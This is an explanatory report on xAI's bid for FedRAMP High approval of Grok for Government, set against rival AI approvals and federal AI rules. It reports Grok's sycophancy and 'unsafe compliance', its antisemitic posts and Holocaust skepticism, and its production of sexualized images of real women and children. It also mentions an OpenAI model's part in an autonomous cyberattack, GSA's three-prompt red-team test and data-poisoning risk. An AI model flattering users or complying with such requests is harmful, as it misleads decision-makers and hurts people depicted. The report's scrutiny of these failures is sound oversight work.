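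The number of automated checks rises with the class. FedRAMP sets these minimums for each indicator:

| Class | Older level | Automated checks per indicator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Low | 1 | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | 2 | Required |
| D | High | 4 | Required |

That comes to 92 checks at Class C if no check covers two indicators. For example, one indicator concerns logging in without passwords. A company might run one program that reads the login settings every hour and another that searches the logs for anyone who still got in with a password. If an engineer switched passwords back on by mistake, the company could find out the same day, whereas a yearly assessment might miss the mistake for months.

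Despite the automation, companies seeking Class B or C still need a recent assessment by an independent firm, though they don't need a sponsor. Not every company passed quickly. According to FedRAMP, the Low pilot initially produced 12 authorizations from 26 submissions, and the Moderate pilot produced 8 from 14, with more to follow in both cases.

### The approvals other companies hold

| Company and product | Route | Level | Date | Sponsor |
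|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok for Government | Rev5 | High (Class D), not yet approved | In process since 10 April 2026 | USDA |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot | Moderate (Class C) | Announced 27 April 2026 | None |
| Perplexity, Enterprise and API Platform | 20x, full rules | Class C | 29 October 2026 | None |
| Google, Gemini for Government | Rev5, within Google Cloud | High (Class D) | Google Cloud certified 4 December 2019; Gemini added later | None; a joint federal board approved Google Cloud |
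| Google, Gemini for Government | 20x pilot | Low (Class B) | 21 January 2026 | None |
| Anthropic, Claude for Government | Not stated by Anthropic | High | Not stated by Anthropic | Not stated by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Within Amazon's government cloud | High | June 2025 | None for Claude itself |
| Anthropic, separate application | 20x | Class unknown, not yet approved | Still open on 23 November 2026 | None |
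| Microsoft, Copilot | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization in April 2026, but FedRAMP dates the service's certification to 9 January. The January date probably marks an approval at the Low level, which OpenAI had planned to finish by early November 2025. A long government shutdown that autumn may explain some of the delay. The certification is still part of a pilot, and FedRAMP requires companies in the pilot to show progress toward the full 20x rules.

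A company can add new models after its product is approved. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its FedRAMP environment in April and added the GPT-5.6 models by August. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, notes that the newer models arrived weeks after one of the company's advanced models was involved in carrying out an autonomous cyberattack. An agency that approves Grok should expect similar changes and will need to judge for itself whether each new model is safe to use.

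Perplexity first reached Class B, which FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* dates to 1 February 2026. On 29 October, according to Secureframe, it became the first service to get Class C under the full rules. Will reports that the new certification allows GSA and USDA to use the product. USDA, Grok's sponsor, therefore already has an AI tool at the level that suits most of its office work, and Perplexity didn't need USDA's sponsorship to reach that level.

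Microsoft's entry is blank because FedRAMP's authorization of GCC High, the Microsoft government cloud that ProPublica investigated, does not by itself show whether Copilot is covered. An agency would have to check that separately.

The number of authorization to operate (ATO) letters is a poor guide to how widely agencies use these products. FedRAMP recorded one letter for ChatGPT in November and two for Gemini's 20x version, according to FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*. FedRAMP has said that agencies use the pilot products widely but that it lacks the data to show this in the Marketplace.

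### Models inside an approved cloud

Google could add its chatbot to a service that reviewers already knew, rather than build a new High service from nothing. Google's *FedRAMP overview* lists Gemini for Government as part of the Google Cloud package, which has been certified since 2019, years before Gemini existed. That package already covered the guards, the data centers and much of the security software.

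Gemini's two approvals cover different uses. Google says the 20x Class B version is for low-sensitivity information that an agency could release publicly. Google's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* requires an agency working at High to put everything inside Assured Workloads, a set of controls for regulated data. An employee who knows only that "Gemini is FedRAMP approved" could easily put a farmer's loan file in the wrong version.

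Anthropic has taken more than one route. It describes its own app, Claude for Government, as authorized at High. Agencies can also use Claude in Amazon's government cloud through Bedrock, a service for running AI models, or through Google's equivalent. Anthropic's ordinary business product, Claude Enterprise, is not FedRAMP authorized. The company has a separate 20x application, which FedRAMP listed as "not yet certified" in late November without giving a class.

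Anthropic points out that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that an AI model is only a component of one. The same Claude model can be part of both an approved service and an unapproved one. When Amazon hosts Claude for a federal agency, Amazon's safeguards protect the agency's data, and the agency relies on Amazon's authorization.

xAI could in principle reach agencies at High in the same way, if an approved cloud company agreed to host Grok and brought it within its authorization. It would have less to build and document. But the host would stand between xAI and its customers, and would probably take a share of the revenue. It might also be slower to add features such as live search. Claude for Government does not yet include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, though agencies can use that tool through Amazon or Google, so a hosted version does not always lag behind the company's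 own.

FedRAMP High authorization does not guarantee customers. Claude had been available at that level through Amazon for about eight months when Trump banned Anthropic from government work in February 2026.

### Level against speed

xAI has chosen a slower route than OpenAI and Perplexity, but High authorization would allow emergency work and other sensitive uses that Class C does not.

So far, the routes differ less in speed than their names imply. OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization 237 days after it joined the priority scheme. Perplexity reached full Class C 344 days after GSA's announcement. On 23 November, xAI had been listed for 227 days and had not finished. These counts are only roughly comparable because they start at different points in each company's preparations.

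The 20x route let companies sell to agencies while working toward a higher certification. Perplexity had its Class B certification 74 days after GSA announced its priority status, and agencies could start using it for low-risk work while Perplexity prepared for Class C. xAI gets no partial approval from its Rev5 application, so if USDA finds a serious problem late in the process, xAI could have spent a year or more on the application without getting any FedRAMP certification.

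xAI's route also depends on one agency's staff and priorities. A company using FedRAMP 20x depends on FedRAMP instead, which could have its own backlog, but a change of leadership at USDA would not stop its application. xAI's advantage is that a large department has publicly said it wants the product. OpenAI and Perplexity had to find their first agency customers separately, though the priority scheme required evidence of demand from several agencies or the council's backing.

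In December 2026, Gemini and Claude are already available to agencies at FedRAMP High. An agency choosing a chatbot gains little by waiting for Grok, unless Grok does some task better or costs much less.

### Why xAI may have chosen a sponsor

The September 2025 deal with GSA provided for an upgrade path to FedRAMP but did not specify which route xAI would use. The reasons for xAI's choice have to be inferred from the options it had.

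Timing best explains why the company used an agency sponsor. When xAI's "in process" status began in April 2026, FedRAMP had just finished the Moderate pilot of 20x and had not opened 20x to the public. FedRAMP planned to take applications from July at the earliest, and only for Classes A, B and C. Its May roadmap still listed the High pilot as a future phase. A company that wanted High for its own service would have had to find a sponsor or wait for FedRAMP to write the 20x rules for High.

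Waiting would have been a mistake, judging by what has happened since. In September FedRAMP proposed a Class D pilot for at most 10 companies, each of which would first need a full Class C certification. Even OpenAI's pilot certification would not have met that requirement. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a guide by an assessment firm, reports that FedRAMP has postponed the pilot until January 2027 and expects this phase to last until at least June, when Rev5 closes to new applications.

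Under a proposal that FedRAMP has not yet adopted, a company would normally have to hold Class C for six months without corrective action before moving up to Class D once the pilot ends. If FedRAMP adopts the proposal, xAI could not switch quickly to 20x and still aim for High. FedRAMP also wants the new Class D to provide more assurance than the High authorization xAI is seeking, and expects few commercial services to make the full investment.

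The Pentagon's Impact Level 5 review may also have influenced xAI's choice of Rev5, since xAI could reuse some of its evidence from that review. Much of that evidence would need a different form for 20x. The usual obstacle to Rev5, the older route, is finding an agency sponsor, and USDA was willing to act as one.

xAI may also have been unable to use 20x, depending on where Grok for Government runs, which is not public. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* says that 20x has so far been open only to services on infrastructure that already had Rev5 certification. FedRAMP plans to admit companies that run their own data centers under its 2027 rules. If the government version runs on xAI's Colossus, 20x was never available to it, and Class C, the obvious fallback, will stay closed to it until those rules are in place. If it runs on an approved host, xAI could apply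 for Class C now.

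## What are the objections to Grok in government, and how are they answered?

Critics point to the antisemitic posts and sexual images of real people that Grok has produced, and to warnings from government testers that the chatbot is too easy to manipulate. GSA replies that it tested Grok and found it usable within its guidelines. A coalition of civic groups argues that federal rules already forbid agencies to use Grok, but those rules are narrower than the coalition suggests. They would restrict USDA most if it used the chatbot for farm loans or food safety.

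### The posts and the images

FedScoop reported that in July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X, Musk's social network, and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish last names. xAI apologized and blamed a code update in a post that CyberScoop dates to 12 July. Two days later the company launched Grok for Government.

An instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims had also apparently been added to Grok's system prompt and later removed. Musk gave another explanation, that the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts". All of these explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes. A company can delete a line from a prompt in minutes, while making a model less compliant usually takes more training, and customers can't easily tell whether it has worked. xAI said it had fixed the problem, according to Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to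 implement Elon Musk's Grok*.

The second scandal began in late December 2025, when X users asked Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images, and it often did. Estimates of the scale differ widely. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) reports about one nonconsensual image a minute on 28 December, while TechCrunch's *Coalition demands federal Grok ban over nonconsensual sexual content* cites reports of thousands an hour. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes researchers who estimated a total of more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children.

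The estimates cover different periods and different kinds of image, so they can't be combined into one figure. The lowest rate, one image a minute, comes to 1,440 a day. At that rate, it would take more than five years to reach three million.

In January Musk announced that xAI would limit its image-making and editing tools to paying customers. This reduces the number of people who can misuse them, but the limit alone does not stop paying customers from requesting the same images. Musk has said he is committed to preventing child exploitation. Neither he nor xAI responded when The Wall Street Journal sought comment for *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

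In August 2025, more than 370,000 Grok conversations turned up in public search results, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*. If a USDA loan officer's chats had been among them, farmers' financial details could have become public. This exposure may matter more to a security reviewer than Grok's better-known failures. A FedRAMP review looks for weaknesses of this kind.

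### What GSA's testers found

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained in August 2025 how the agency tests AI models. According to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, testers run a model without a system prompt, then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one. The results go to a safety board. GSA approves whole families of models rather than single versions.

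This is a sensible way to test a chatbot with Grok's history. Suppose testers ask about the Holocaust under all three conditions. If the model gives false answers only under the negative prompt, an agency can reduce the risk by controlling who writes the prompt. If it also gives false answers with no prompt, the problem is probably in the model.

By late September the team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4. It tried to reproduce the faults seen in July, looked for systematic bias and searched for the root cause. GSA's data office then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines, an official says in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official did not mention a decision on Grok 3, which agencies could also buy by then. GSA does not appear to have published its scores, its test questions or the guidelines, so outsiders cannot tell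 how well Grok 4 performed.

Even after that decision, GSA kept Grok off USAi, the platform where federal employees can try different models. This was a change from July 2025, when GSA had approved Grok for GSAi, an earlier platform, according to two sources cited in FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government*. That autumn, Fast Company reported that safety testing was still going on.

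Grok was still missing from USAi in February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. GSA officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site anyway, so the logo appeared there, but the site offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. No public sign has emerged since then that GSA has added Grok to USAi, though Grok now helps power GSA's America.gov.

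A GSA team that studies AI had meanwhile sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. According to the report, the problems "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and are not confined to rare cases. Wilkins writes in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, and that the agency considered Grok too sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell users what they want to hear. A loan officer who asks a sycophantic chatbot to confirm that a farmer is a bad risk may get agreement even when the farmer's file suggests otherwise.

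### Why GSA sells Grok anyway

Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told The Wall Street Journal that the agency had followed its usual procedures and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". He did not dispute the report's findings.

GSA's two conclusions are compatible. In September it allowed Grok 4 under guidelines, while its later report criticized "unguarded configurations", which presumably means Grok without the instructions and filters an agency would normally add. GSA also takes on less responsibility when it lists a product than when it runs one on USAi, where it is responsible for what employees see.

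Still, it is odd to sell a chatbot to the whole government while considering it too risky for a platform built for experiments. If Grok is safe only with the right safeguards, buyers need to know what those are. GSA has suggested prompts, not specific to Grok, that tell chatbots to stay nonpartisan and never knowingly make false statements. These are useful, but an overly compliant model may follow a user's request to ignore them.

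It is also unclear how much the tests influenced the decision to sell. The White House asked for Grok to be put back on the schedule about a month before GSA's favorable result became public. Particle.news says the listing followed internal reviews, so GSA may already have had the result by then.

### Warnings from the Pentagon and the NSA

The Wall Street Journal also described several reviews by defense and intelligence officials. Here they are alongside GSA's.

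| Reviewer | When | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 2024 | Grok had security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not |
| Pentagon's AI office | Under President Biden | Sources of training data hard to trace, weak guardrails, and too little effort by xAI to attack its own product |
| GSA's safety team | By September 2025 | Grok 4 usable within GSA's guidelines |
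| Pentagon's responsible AI team | Before mid-February 2026 | Memos raised safety issues and questioned Grok's fit with government ethics and standards |
| GSA's AI team | By February 2026 | Tendency toward "unsafe compliance" when unguarded |
| Unnamed government reviewers | "Recent" in February 2026 | Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning |

Data poisoning means corrupting the information a model learns from. For example, someone might fill the web with false claims about a pesticide, hoping a future version of the chatbot would repeat them to farmers.

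Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, and none of it includes scores. The NSA's review is classified and took place eight months before xAI launched Grok for Government, so it may be a poor guide to the current models. But the warnings came from several agencies under two presidents, so they are hard to dismiss as one office's grudge or partisan hostility to Musk.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Johnson did not confirm this. He referred the newspaper to a post in which he praised his team and said it had faced "impossible situations".

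Officials did judge Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Having fewer inhibitions may be an advantage there, but it would not help a USDA office answer farmers' questions.

### Do federal rules forbid Grok?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, organized coalition letters to OMB in August 2025, October 2025 and February 2026. Press reports usually mention more than 30 groups, but the February letter lists exactly 30, including Common Cause and the Consumer Federation of America. Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups behind the first letter oppose many of Trump's policies, but they based their case on one of his orders.

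In their February letter, the groups argued that federal rules require AI to be accurate and neutral and require agencies to stop using systems whose risks they cannot control. They said Grok had failed on accuracy, neutrality and safety, so agencies must stop using it. They asked OMB to suspend the OneGov deal, investigate how agencies adopted Grok, and release all safety tests. They also asked whether anyone had checked Grok against Trump's order, and on what legal basis it remained available.

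The coalition is right that accuracy and neutrality are requirements. The order, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agency heads to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool.

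Grok has clearly violated the first principle at least once. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), the chatbot said it was skeptical that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. The coalition adds that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Senate in September 2025 that models producing Holocaust denial or antisemitic content violate the requirements. This is a paraphrase, but it fits the order's wording.

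A breach of neutrality is harder to prove. Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so an accidental fault would not count. The "not shy away" instruction is better evidence because someone presumably wrote it on purpose, but the order also lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such instructions. The sexual images fit neither principle well, since the objection to them is not about accuracy or partisanship.

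One false answer does not disqualify a model either, because every chatbot sometimes gives false answers and agencies could not buy any under that standard. The order tells OMB to allow for technical limitations and to avoid being too prescriptive. The coalition can appeal to OMB, but it cannot sue under the order because the order creates no rights that outsiders can enforce in court.

#### The rules for buying

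OMB's director issued detailed instructions in December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo applies the two principles to any large language model that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it, but exempts national security systems. The coalition's February letter does not name the memo, although the memo is the most direct support for the groups' case.

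The memo requires the new terms in any order placed after 11 December 2025. USDA announced its plan to use Grok in April 2026, so any order it has placed since then should contain them. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts, such as the OneGov deal of September 2025, where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract.

Under those terms, xAI would have to supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. USDA could also ask for system prompts and the results of xAI's bias tests. If xAI refused to correct a violation, USDA could end the contract.

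Hickok (2026), whose organization signed the coalition's letter, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, because USDA could receive a complete set of documents without anyone outside xAI having tested whether Grok's answers are neutral. But the memo doesn't prevent USDA from running its own tests.

#### The duty to stop

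The coalition bases its claim that agencies must stop using Grok mainly on *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, April 2025), an earlier OMB memo known as M-25-21. The memo says that agencies "must cease the use of the AI" when they cannot properly reduce the risks. But that sentence is in a paragraph about high-impact AI, and the coalition's letter omits this limit.

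The duty therefore depends on how an agency uses Grok. An employee who asks it to shorten a press release is not making a high-impact decision, even though the public version behaved badly in January. Small pilots can be exempt from the minimum safeguards, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them in writing. The memo does not support an immediate government-wide ban.

OMB's policy could still restrict USDA a good deal, however. Using Grok to decide farm loans would count as high-impact, and OMB presumes that AI is also high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions in emergency services or food safety. A use can still be high-impact even if a person checks the result. For such uses, USDA would have to test Grok under realistic conditions, assess its likely effects, have someone uninvolved in the project review that assessment, and monitor the results. People harmed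 by a decision should be able to get a human review and, where appropriate, appeal.

According to the memo, this process is separate from the authorization to operate (ATO). USDA could sign an ATO for Grok and still be barred from using it on loan decisions. The coalition's argument is therefore strongest for the sensitive work that would justify FedRAMP High. USDA also looks least prepared for that work, since it missed OMB's April 2026 deadline for these safeguards.

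In its October letter, the coalition also claimed that M-25-21 requires GSA to publish its assessment of Grok. This seems to stretch the text. The memo requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers and of decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. It doesn't clearly require a public report on every product GSA offers for sale. Publishing the assessment would still be a good idea.

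### Would the government version behave better?

Supporters of Grok could reply that the scandals involved the public chatbot on X, while agencies would use a separate version with its own settings. This is partly right. USDA could turn off image generation, which would remove the tool behind the January scandal. If an update or a stray instruction caused the July posts, xAI could keep such changes out of the government version. When GSA studied Grok 3, it was able to access the model through Microsoft's cloud and choose its own system prompt.

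But GSA's later report attributes Grok's behavior to more than a stray instruction. If Grok tends to comply with unsafe requests whenever nothing stops it, a government version built on the same model will probably share that tendency and depend on safeguards that can fail or that xAI can change in an update.

xAI has also had time to improve Grok. GSA's September 2025 result covered Grok 3 and Grok 4, and no public government test appears to cover the version that USDA is reviewing. An article in Lawfare argues that when an AI system presents a serious risk, federal policy expects agencies to look at it again rather than rely on an earlier approval. By that standard GSA's result is out of date, since it came before the image scandal. GSA says that it monitors models continuously, but it has not published what it found in Grok afterward.

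USDA could find out with fairly little effort. Its volunteer red team could run GSA's three-prompt test on the version under review, with the settings employees would have, and repeat it whenever xAI changes the model.

### The case for Grok

xAI and the administration have mostly argued that Grok is useful and that the government should have a choice of suppliers. Announcing the OneGov deal, Musk said that xAI had the most capable AI models in the world. Gruenbaum called adopting Grok essential to an efficient government and to winning "the global AI race", according to Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business*. GSA kept its deals with AI companies short so that no single model would dominate, Fortune (2025) reported.

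The argument about competition is good, because an agency that depends on one company has trouble if the price rises or the relationship breaks down. Agencies using Claude discovered this when Trump banned Anthropic. xAI had also agreed to let the military use its models in all lawful situations, which Anthropic refused to do. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies.

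The claim that Grok is the best model is weaker. Gregory Allen, who worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy and is now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wall Street Journal in February 2026 that he did not believe Grok and Claude were "peers in performance," referring to the full range of abilities the military needs. Models change quickly, so that judgment may no longer hold.

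Katie Miller, then working for xAI, called Grok the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government" in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), within a week of the apology for the MechaHitler posts. xAI could support the claim by publishing how Grok and its rivals score on the same factual questions.

M-25-21, which the coalition cites as a reason to remove Grok, also gives the administration some support. Most of the memo's opening pages urge agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucratic obstacles. USDA can fairly say it is doing what OMB asked, provided it also carries out the safeguards.

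### Letters from Congress

House Democrats raised many of the same questions in a July 2025 letter to GSA about cybersecurity and privacy, including how Grok would fit with FedRAMP. Wilkinson reported that they requested GSA's communications with xAI and the Pentagon and the names of the staff evaluating the company's models. They also requested the full history of a public code repository that GSA had taken down after reporters asked about it.

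In September 2025, Senator Warren wrote to the Pentagon about its xAI contract, which a former contracting official said "came out of nowhere" (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Ossoff's office, senators objected to putting Grok on the Pentagon's network.

Warren raised the most specific objections in her letter of 15 March 2026. She gave Defense Secretary Hegseth until 30 March to answer ten questions and requests about Grok in classified systems. She asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its normal testing, how it would prevent leaks and data poisoning, and whether it had made xAI address the concerns of GSA and the NSA.

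There is no known public reply to any of these letters. The Pentagon may have answered privately, especially on classified matters. It went ahead with both deployments later in 2026. The letters went to GSA and the Pentagon, so USDA has not had to answer similar questions about its sponsorship.

### Reactions to USDA's sponsorship

When the sponsorship became public, Fast Company wrote that other officials were hesitating over Grok's past controversies and "failed safety reviews". Grok 4 passed GSA's review in 2025, so that phrase fits the later warnings better.

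Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that FedRAMP authorization for Grok would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI. She said the administration's own policy is to avoid companies whose models have clear political agendas, and that Grok "absolutely" has one.

Her prediction is plausible, though she did not cite a poll or a test to support it. People who remember the MechaHitler posts may think approval means the government doesn't care what its chatbots output, even though FedRAMP assesses only security. USDA could reduce that risk by explaining what the approval covers and publishing its own tests of Grok's answers.

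In June 2026 a former xAI engineer alleged that the company fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety and wider AI risks (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). USDA therefore has a reason to ask xAI how employees can report safety problems and whether anyone has reported one about Grok for Government, though the allegation does not show that the government version is unsafe.
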